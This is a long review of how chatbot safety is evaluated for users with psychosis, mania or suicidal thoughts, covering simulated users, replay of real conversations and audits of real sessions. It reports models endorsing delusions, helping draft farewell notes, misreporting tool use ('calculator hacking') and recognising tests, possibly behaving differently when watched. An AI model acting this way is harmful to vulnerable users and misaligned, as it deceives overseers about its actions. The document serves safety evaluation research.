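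Both experiments start from the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more. In one, a model rewrote the preceding user message to make it calmer, and the target model generated new replies to both the original and the calmer message. The model answered the original again because a reply picked for its high score would tend to score lower on a second draw even if nothing had changed. The calmer message led to much safer replies. In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next reply was safer than in the unchanged version, and the difference stayed at about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale over five further turns, without clearly fading.

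Judging by the reported test statistics, rewriting the user's message had an average effect of about 1.7 standard deviations on the next reply, and rewriting the chatbot's reply had an average effect of about 0.4. So the chatbot responds to what the user writes, which answers the reviewer's alternative explanation. The evidence for a full loop is weaker, because the researchers scored the chatbot's later replies but not the simulated user's state of mind. The improvement could have come from a calmer user or from the target model staying consistent with its own safer reply. The simulated user was also a language model instructed to find a failure. The reviewer was satisfied and recommended publication.

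### Healthy users and clinicians

Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents, in 18 conversations per model. The chatbots behaved significantly better with these users, and the researchers conclude that the risk is specific to vulnerable users. The comparison is rather broad, though. A healthy user who wants a chatbot to glorify an extreme mental state gives it much less to glorify than a manic user does, so the two conversations differ in nearly everything the user writes.

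Another reviewer objected that the original study relied entirely on simulated conversations and automated scoring. In response, the researchers had 27 doctors rate 375 individual exchanges, without telling them which model had written the reply or how the judge model had scored it. The doctors mostly found the user's messages plausible. The judge's safety ratings agreed with the doctors' about as well as the doctors' ratings agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.41 respectively.

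This is an easy standard to meet, because the doctors agreed so little among themselves. They saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation, and none of the ten who named a specialty was a psychiatrist. Scores from two judge models that rated whole conversations correlated much more closely, at 0.91, but models can make the same mistakes. One of the study's psychiatrists, who had helped write the profiles, also scored a third of the conversations. His agreement with the judge was 0.73 on a somewhat stricter measure.

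Part of the disagreement may come from the subject, psychosis. The first reviewer noted that validating feelings and normalising strange experiences are basic to good therapy for psychosis, so whether a validating reply is harmful depends on what it validates. Under the published scoring rules, validation is concerning only in certain cases, such as when it endorses a harmful belief or discourages the user from seeking help.

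The paper calls its results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot represent all the ways mental illness appears. This is right as a claim about which failures exist, since more profiles could only add to the list. But the paper also calls a "modest per-conversation risk floor" consequential at population scale, and SIM-VAIL does not provide a per-conversation rate for real users. Most real users are neither ill nor looking for a harmful reply, so they could meet these failures far less often than the simulated users did.

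### Matched controls

To find out whether a feature of a user causes failures, an evaluator can change that feature and hold everything else as constant as possible. Aquilina and colleagues did this for delusions in June 2026. They started from 40 public reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions and had a model recombine features of those reports into 30 personas. Each persona has two versions, which share the same opening turns and go through the same stages of distress over 16 turns, from none to self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to hurt others. One version also holds a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot is sentient or that the user has received a divine revelation. The study comprises 4,200 conversations with six models, and some of those conversations tested possible remedies.

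The judge checked whether each reply pointed the user towards professional or social support. In the last four turns, the most dangerous ones, OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of its replies to users who were only distressed and in 8.3% of its replies to delusional users, a 4.5-fold drop and the largest in the study. Two other small models also did so less often when the user was delusional, while GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often. Averaging the results of all six models would have hidden these opposite effects.

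The weaker models detected the distress of delusional users but went along with their stories. When the researchers instructed the models to assess the user's state before replying, the models identified moderate distress in at least 88% of these last turns with delusional users, and in at least 93% with the others. Without the control conversations, one might have concluded that these small models were simply bad at handling a crisis.

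A matched control doesn't help with every measure. In the distress-only conversations, under 6% of replies confirmed a delusion, compared with 41% to 61% for the four open-weight models when the user was delusional. Most of that difference follows from the design, because the control users had no delusion to confirm.

The matching also weakens as the conversation goes on. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so after a few turns the two versions no longer share a history, and a difference at turn 14 reflects both the delusion and everything it has led to. Aquilina and colleagues raise this problem for their comparison of remedies and suggest replaying frozen conversations instead. As in the self-treatment study, the researchers set the target models to choose the most probable word every time, so this study can't measure rare failures either.

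### Transluce's 157 users

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger simulation in *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* on 31 August 2026. In more than 50,000 conversations, 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

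To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Axios article *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, the two companies scanned their users' chats and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations.

Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce tested old and new models with the same profiles, so the improvement is real for these 157 users. The percentages would change with a different set of users, and Transluce designed many of these 157 as difficult edge cases.

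Many of the remaining failures began with a practical request. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about their own suicide. In the few cases where they helped someone prepare for death, the request was also usually for a practical task, such as drafting farewell notes to relatives. Axios reports that replies increasingly mix help and harm, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the note. A judge that checked only for a crisis hotline would pass such a reply.

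Transluce also had access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that most evaluators lack, which let it compare the companies' consumer apps with the interfaces they offer to software developers. SIM-VAIL used the developer interfaces, which lack some features of the apps, such as memory of earlier chats and extra safeguards. Transluce found that, apart from banners listing sources of help, the apps were not generally safer. It could not make this comparison for older models like GPT-4o, which the companies no longer offer in their apps.

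### The users nobody simulated

Half of Transluce's 14 behaviours, including the creative-writing failures, are exploratory ones that the researchers identified during the evaluation. If they had tested only users in obvious crisis, recent models would have looked safer than they are.

How much a gap of this kind can matter follows from simple arithmetic. Let wₖ be the share of real conversations that resemble profile k, and fₖ the probability that the target model fails in one of them. Let w₀ be the share that resembles no profile in the test. Since the failure probability in those conversations is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, all that the test can establish is

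Σ wₖfₖ ≤ overall failure probability ≤ Σ wₖfₖ + w₀

If the profiles cover 99.9% of real conversations and the target model never fails with any of them, the overall failure probability could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Testing alone could rule out a probability above 1 in 100,000 only if the profiles covered all but 1 in 100,000 conversations. Running the same profiles more often improves the estimates of fₖ but does not change w₀. An evaluator can lower the upper limit by arguing that the missing users are at low risk, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the test.

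The missing users probably include some at high risk. Aquilina and colleagues simulated three kinds of delusion but left out others, including delusions of persecution, so their test would not include the man with the headlights. SIM-VAIL has users like him, but its profiles do not vary by sex or gender and, by the paper's own account, miss much of the variation in age, language and culture. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies, which leaves everyday conversations about stress or a difficult relationship largely untested. Even a test that simulates the right vulnerabilities can miss failures if it gives users the wrong intents. If SIM-VAIL's users with OCD had only asked for reassurance, conversations with them would have seemed almost harmless.

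The shares wₖ are usually unknown too. SIM-VAIL gives each of its 30 combinations the same number of conversations, so its averages apply to a population in which mania is as common as depression. This equal split is convenient for comparing conditions but isn't usable as a reference distribution.

Covering more profiles also leaves fewer runs for each. If Transluce's conversations were spread evenly, each model variant had about 650, or about four with each simulated user. SIM-VAIL ran three for each combination of profile and model. If a model fails with a certain profile once in 100 conversations, three runs will miss the failure 97% of the time. In SIM-VAIL, about three quarters of the variation in scores was between combinations of profile and model, and the rest was between repeats of the same combination. An evaluator looking for new kinds of failure will therefore usually learn more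 from a new profile than from another repeat. But estimating how often a rare failure occurs within one profile takes a great many repeats.

Coverage also includes conversation length. A reviewer of SIM-VAIL noted that people in some of the recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness and began with a question about pi. The simulated users in SIM-VAIL who most resemble him are the healthy controls, and their conversations lasted at most ten turns.

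## How well simulated users stand in for real people

The failure rates in the last section are rates with simulated users. They apply to real people only as far as the simulated users behave like them, which evaluators can check by asking four questions, each harder to answer than the one before:

- *Messages:* could a reader tell a simulated user's messages from a real person's?
- *Behaviour:* over many conversations, do simulated users hold back information, object, repeat themselves and give up as often as people do?
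- *Outcomes:* does the target model do equally well with both?
- *Rare failures:* do conversations go badly wrong equally often, and for the same reasons?

Simulated users can pass one test of realism and fail another. A thousand copies of one real transcript would pass any test of whether the messages look human, but they would show how only one person behaves. Similar average outcomes can also hide different failures. Systems A and B had almost the same mean score, but only B had dangerous conversations.

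### Messages that look human

Evaluators of mental-health simulators often rely on clinicians' impressions. *SimAI* (2026) builds simulated patients from a network that links triggers, thoughts, emotions and behaviour, and each conversational turn activates part of the network. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and, on average, rated the conversations more authentic than those with other simulators. The doctors who reviewed SIM-VAIL's exchanges also found most of the user messages plausible. Such ratings can reveal that a simulated patient is exaggerated, but a clinician who sees one patient at a time can't tell whether the simulator produces too many patients of that kind.

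Software can be harder to fool. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, ran Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on opening messages. On average it gave real users' messages a 90% likelihood of being human, but only 3% to those of GPT-4o playing a user, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o to be brief and make occasional typos. (A target model might pick up on the same signs and recognise the test, a problem for the next section.)

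Naous and colleagues argue that chat models imitate users poorly because their training rewards complete and orderly answers, while real users write fragments and reveal what they want gradually. They therefore trained a model called UserLM-8b on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT to predict the user's next message or the end of the conversation. Its messages scored 80% for human-likeness on Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Using a stronger chat model to play the user did not reliably help, and GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two of six measures.

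Making simulated users' messages more humanlike also changed how often the assistant succeeded. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with maths and programming problems, it succeeded 74.6% of the time if another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% if UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they report no results for people on the same problems, so we can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to GPT-4o's success rate with real users.

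### Behaviour over many conversations

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a framework called realsim to compare whole sets of real and simulated conversations. They collected 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas, including mental health, and summarised the task in each. Seven simulators then pursued the same tasks with a chatbot. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features: length, intent, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, language, personal details, knowledge and errors.

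Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 309 to 2,102 for the six simulators made by prompting an ordinary chat model. These simulators also tended to praise the chatbot more, express more joy and reveal more about their relationships and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to, so tests that use them may make chatbots look better than they are.

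UserLM-8b came closest to real behaviour overall. Its feedback differed from that of real users by 6.7 on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 25 to 45 for the other six simulators. It had an advantage, because some of the real conversations came from the dataset its developers had trained it on. It also failed to reproduce how emotion varies by subject, such as real users expressing sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names. A simulator can therefore express about the right amount of sadness overall but the wrong amount in the conversations that a safety evaluator cares about.

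A more detailed profile can make a simulated user less realistic. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a persona written for each task instead of the generic "a human user", the distance between its disclosure of personal details and that of real users rose from 58.0 to 91.5. In a safety test, a simulated user who recites a profile may mention a diagnosis, a recent loss and a lack of sleep in the first few messages. This gives the chatbot clear warning signs that a real person might never have given it.

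Simulated users can also behave differently from people and still get similar results. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users, all about planning travel, recipes, gifts or learning new skills. Except when choosing gifts, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, while people more often worked step by step. The conversations were still similarly useful, but this is weak evidence because the two groups' tasks and assistants were partly different.

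### Rerunning tau-bench with 451 people

The most thorough comparison so far is a customer service study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests, such as changing a booking or returning an order, while a language model plays the customer. In the study, 451 people played the customer instead. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and the researchers compared them with 31 simulators.

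They summarise the comparison in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six parts. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how customers share information, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these parts averages several simple measures, such as the share of polite messages. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the human value, the score is

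100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth part compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The sixth is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers across five levels of difficulty. The researchers also scored the groups of people against each other to see how high a realistic simulator could score.

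| Part of the index | People against people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
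| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, well below the 92.7 between people. GPT-4o came close to the human level on success rates, but its communication style was nothing like a real customer's. UserLM-8b, the most realistic simulator in realsim, did worse than GPT-4o on five of the six parts here. It sometimes confused its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. A simulator that works well in everyday chats can therefore fail at a role with detailed instructions, such as a safety evaluator's user profile.

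The main fault of ordinary chat models as simulated users was that they were too cooperative. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Where a person might type only a name and a postcode, GPT-4o wrote full sentences and volunteered information the agent would need next. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o tended to politely suggest another approach.

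This cooperation made the agent look better. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8%. At that highest rate, the agent failed nearly 40% less often than it did with people. The four simulators trained specially to imitate people or users, including UserLM-8b, gave success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

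They also tried to fix this by telling GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty, which had been about right at 7%, rose to 13%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

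Even a perfect score on the behavioural parts would be weak evidence that a simulator reproduces rare conversations, because the formula compares averages. For example, 2% of real customers might be furious in every message and the rest never. A simulator whose customers are all furious in 2% of their messages would then get full marks for anger, even though none of them stays angry. The study used American crowd workers playing assigned roles, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to clinical or open-ended conversations.

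### Where outcomes agreed, and where they didn't

Tests with simulated users have sometimes agreed well with tests with real people. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents and rated how well the assistant did. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and a judge model rated those conversations. The researchers averaged the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups per task. With basic instructions for the simulated users, the human and simulated averages had a rank correlation of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. With detailed user profiles, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70, and the simulation cost less than 3% as much as human testing.

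Copying a person's grammar and writing habits had only a limited effect on agreement between simulated and real users, while copying how the person interacted, such as how much they wrote and how they asked for clarification, helped most in tutoring. The conditions were favourable, because a model had extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. Averaging over groups also removes the variation that matters for rare failures. Among pairs of people who worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, 42% gave interaction ratings more than one point apart on the ten-point scale.

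An Oxford-led medical trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), had a much worse result. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked what kind of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, ten times for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot.

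With a chatbot's help, real people chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. Simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

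The simulation did not reliably show which scenarios would cause people trouble. Among people using GPT-4o, the success rate was only about 33 percentage points higher on a scenario that every simulated patient got right than on one that they all got wrong. The differences for Llama 3 and Command R+ were 31 and 20 points, with wide margins of error. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated patients' success at naming relevant conditions and real people's.

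This result probably differs from that of Dou and colleagues partly because the two studies compared different things. Their 27 groups included both strong and weak assistants, and a large difference in quality can be detected even with an unrealistic simulated user. In the medical trial, the simulator had to predict where people would go wrong, which depends on how they describe their symptoms and interpret the answer. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information needed to identify the condition.

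### Failing for different reasons

Even if simulated and real users produced equal failure rates, the simulated results would mislead developers if the causes were different. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined failed tau-bench conversations, 45 with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. In 62.2% of the human failures, the customer was the source of the problem, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's own mistakes and could miss that it can't cope with a confused customer.

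The simulators also represented some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and real success rates averaged 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the latter group. Results depended on the choice of simulator too. With the same agent, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

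Bean and colleagues describe a failure that averages miss. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage to the chatbots being tested, which included GPT-4o. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. If small differences in wording can decide the outcome, simulated users have to write in as many different ways as real people do, because only a few of those ways may lead to the dangerous reply.

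None of these studies measured whether simulated users in crisis get dangerous replies as often as real ones do. The evidence on rare failures comes from studies of shopping, travel and invented illnesses, and it gives little reason to expect simulated users to match real ones better in mental health.

### Twenty thousand real sessions

Another approach is to study real use, as Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Simulations* for Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and partly funded the research of a fifth.

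Ash and other models were first run on four published test sets. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each repeated 100 times, Ash's replies were harmful 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for six general-purpose models. All the models scored close to 100% on two of the other test sets, so those sets could no longer distinguish between them.

The researchers then took 20,000 real sessions, half from September and half from December 2025. A judge model flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier, which displays a banner with crisis resources, had already flagged 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The other three, all about self-harm, were the only confirmed failures, or 0.015% of all sessions.

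The study can't show whether the test sets over- or underestimate the risk for a given kind of user, so the factor of 400 between the test and audit results shouldn't be read as how much the test prompts exaggerated the danger. Every test prompt concerned a dangerous subject, but clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only 6 of 600 randomly chosen sessions. The tests measured harmful content, while the audit measured missing crisis resources. The tests also ran the model without the classifier and banners that protected real users.

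The random sample has a similar limit. Ash offered crisis resources in all six of the risky sessions, and Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that failures affect at most about 0.5% of all sessions. For a person at risk, though, the relevant figure is the success rate in risky sessions, which was six out of six, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. The audit also covered only users who had agreed to share their data, and it was designed to find suicidal thoughts and self-harm, not delusional spirals like Allan Brooks's.

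Real sessions contain things that a profile writer would be unlikely to invent. One user devised a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how urgent the danger was. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and provided crisis resources.

### Errors in both directions

A simulated failure rate can be higher than the real one even when simulated users are too agreeable, and lower even when evaluators make them difficult, so it is not generally a safe lower or upper limit. Suppose that 99% of real users with some odd belief bring it up twice in a conversation and 1% bring it up twenty times. If the target model fails in 1 in 10,000 of the short exchanges and 1 in 10 of the persistent ones, the true failure rate is about 0.11%, and the persistent users account for about 91% of the failures.

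A uniform simulator whose users all bring the belief up twice would describe 99% of users correctly, but it would give a rate of 0.01%, one eleventh of the true rate, because it leaves out the users in the tail. A failure-seeking simulator whose users all persist twenty times would give a rate of 10%, about ninety times the true rate.

Chat models playing users seem to give up too easily. Naous and colleagues had an assistant respond to a question by admitting that it didn't know and proposing another subject. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to its original question in 71% of cases, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b. A simulated version of the man with the headlights might accept the first suggestion to talk about sleep, where the real man would return to the signals. The same chat models also rarely end a conversation themselves, and extra turns give the target model more chances to fail.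 A simulator can therefore lower the failure rate by giving up easily and raise it by prolonging the conversation.

Success rates with simulated users on tau-bench were also too low on some tasks and too high on others. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of this is a selection effect, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by those same few runs, and five failures in a row are often partly bad luck. But because the errors go in both directions, a single correction factor, such as halving every simulated failure rate, would not work.

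### Reweighting by shares of users

If the simulated users within each profile were realistic, an evaluator could still correct for having tested the profiles in the wrong proportions, by weighting each profile's failure rate fₖ by its real share wₖ, as in the last section:

population failure rate = Σ wₖfₖ

Suppose the target model fails in 30% of conversations with a profile that fits 0.07% of users. OpenAI estimated that this share of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The profile contributes 0.0007 × 0.30 = 0.00021, or 0.021%, to the population failure rate. If every user had one conversation, this profile alone would account for 210 failures per million users.

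The evaluator can measure the 30% fairly precisely. With 1,000 test conversations, sampling error would be about 3 percentage points either way, putting the contribution between 0.019% and 0.023%. The share is much harder to estimate. If it could be a third as large or three times as large, the contribution could be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.063%, and another 10,000 test conversations would barely narrow that range.

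An error of that size is easy to make. If the true share were 0.02% and a detector wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of the other users, the measured share would be about 0.07%. The weight also depends on the unit. OpenAI's figure for messages was 0.01%, which would cut the contribution to 0.003%. If fₖ is a failure rate per conversation, the right weight is the profile's share of conversations, which OpenAI did not publish.

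For very common profiles, the larger problem is measuring the failure rate. If the other 99.93% of users had a failure rate of 0.02%, they would contribute about as many failures as the vulnerable profile. A test with 1,000 of them would probably find no failures, but that result would also be compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, they would contribute fourteen times as many failures as the vulnerable profile.

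Reweighting changes only the mix of profiles. If simulated users with psychosis abandon a delusion more readily than real ones do, f is wrong for that profile, and reweighting can't correct it. Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. That works for tasks like returning an air purifier, but a comparison with people during a psychotic episode has to use conversations that have already taken place.

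## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Evaluators can reuse real people's messages instead of simulating a user. They take a conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. The part they keep is called the prefix. A judge scores the new reply, which no user ever sees.

Suppose the man who thinks cars are signalling to him had really talked to a chatbot, and his third message asked for help keeping a log. The prefix would contain his three messages and the older model's first two replies. The evaluator would replace the older model's third reply, the table of flashes, with one from the new model. If the new model suggested sleep and a doctor instead of a log, the judge would give that reply a low harm score.

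Write h for a prefix that ends with a user's message, and D_old(h) for how often that prefix occurs in conversations with the old model. Replay then estimates

replayed failure rate = Σ D_old(h) × P_new(failure | h)

The formula no longer includes the simulated user, q, because real people wrote all the messages, although they wrote them to the old model.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They picked the user messages at random, so dangerous conversations were as rare in the sample as in real traffic. A judge model then checked each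 new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.

Unlike most safety tests, these forecasts can turn out to be wrong, because after the release the same judge labels real replies and the researchers compare the predicted and real rates. The four models allow three forecasts, each made by replaying conversations from the previous model. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving their software. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final predictions were blind, although GPT-5.4 was already in use.

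The main result is that replay predicted the direction of change more often than OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. In nine categories of forbidden content, such as hate or help with self-harm, there were 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). However, three of the challenging prompts' six misses were about extremism, where they drew no bad replies from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, replay would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10.

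Replay also predicts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically come out as about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
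|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer could also forecast without replay by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is less useful because developers don't know in advance which rates will change.

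The simple rule did better in all three mental-health categories. Chance may explain the errors for delusions and self-harm, since a rate of 3.1 in 100,000 is only about six replies in a sample of 200,000. Chance can't easily explain the error for emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast.

The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their replay software and the real ChatGPT, which better engineering could reduce. Even so, calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through the replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release.

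OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Finding an unknown kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, which put the threshold at about 1 in 35,000 for 700,000 replies. To measure rarer failures, an evaluator has to make them more common in the sample and then correct the estimate for that change.

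The rates are also shares of replies, so they don't show whether the failures came from many users or from a single spiral.

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. The company predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer forbidden mental-health replies than GPT-5.5, with the rate falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much since making them.

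### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make its failure rate look too low. Replay should reduce this problem because the messages are real. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, comparing real traffic, replayed conversations and a range of conventional tests:

| Sign of recognition | Real traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
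|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's written reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Its written reasoning considers how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 could hardly tell replayed conversations from real traffic. It seemed to recognise conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

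The conventional tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming. None involved a conversation with a simulated user in distress, so the figures near 100% don't show how often a model would recognise that the users in SIM-VAIL or Transluce's evaluation are simulated. The two measures of written reasoning also miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, though a monitor that read the model's reasoning judged that awareness of being tested affected its decisions more in the scheming and cheating tests than in replay.

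### DelusionEval

A random sample of ChatGPT traffic contains few conversations like Allan Brooks's. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) therefore collected transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They looked for 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or helping with self-harm. For each behaviour, they selected up to 50 stretches of up to 20 messages in which it was especially frequent. This gave 589 separate histories with 12,591 messages.

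The researchers replay each stretch one user message at a time. The new model answers the first message, a judge model scores the answer, and the researchers then discard it. When the new model answers the second message, the history in front of it contains the original chatbot's first reply instead of its own. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed three of the behaviours, each measured on the histories chosen for it:

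| Model | Endorses a delusion | Facilitates self-harm | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4 | 7.0 | 28.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 7.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 3.0 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.0 |

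GPT-5.4 did best on all three, but newer and larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed delusional behaviour in about 50% of replies, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions, but it also rarely discouraged self-harm, so ranking models on either behaviour alone would be misleading.

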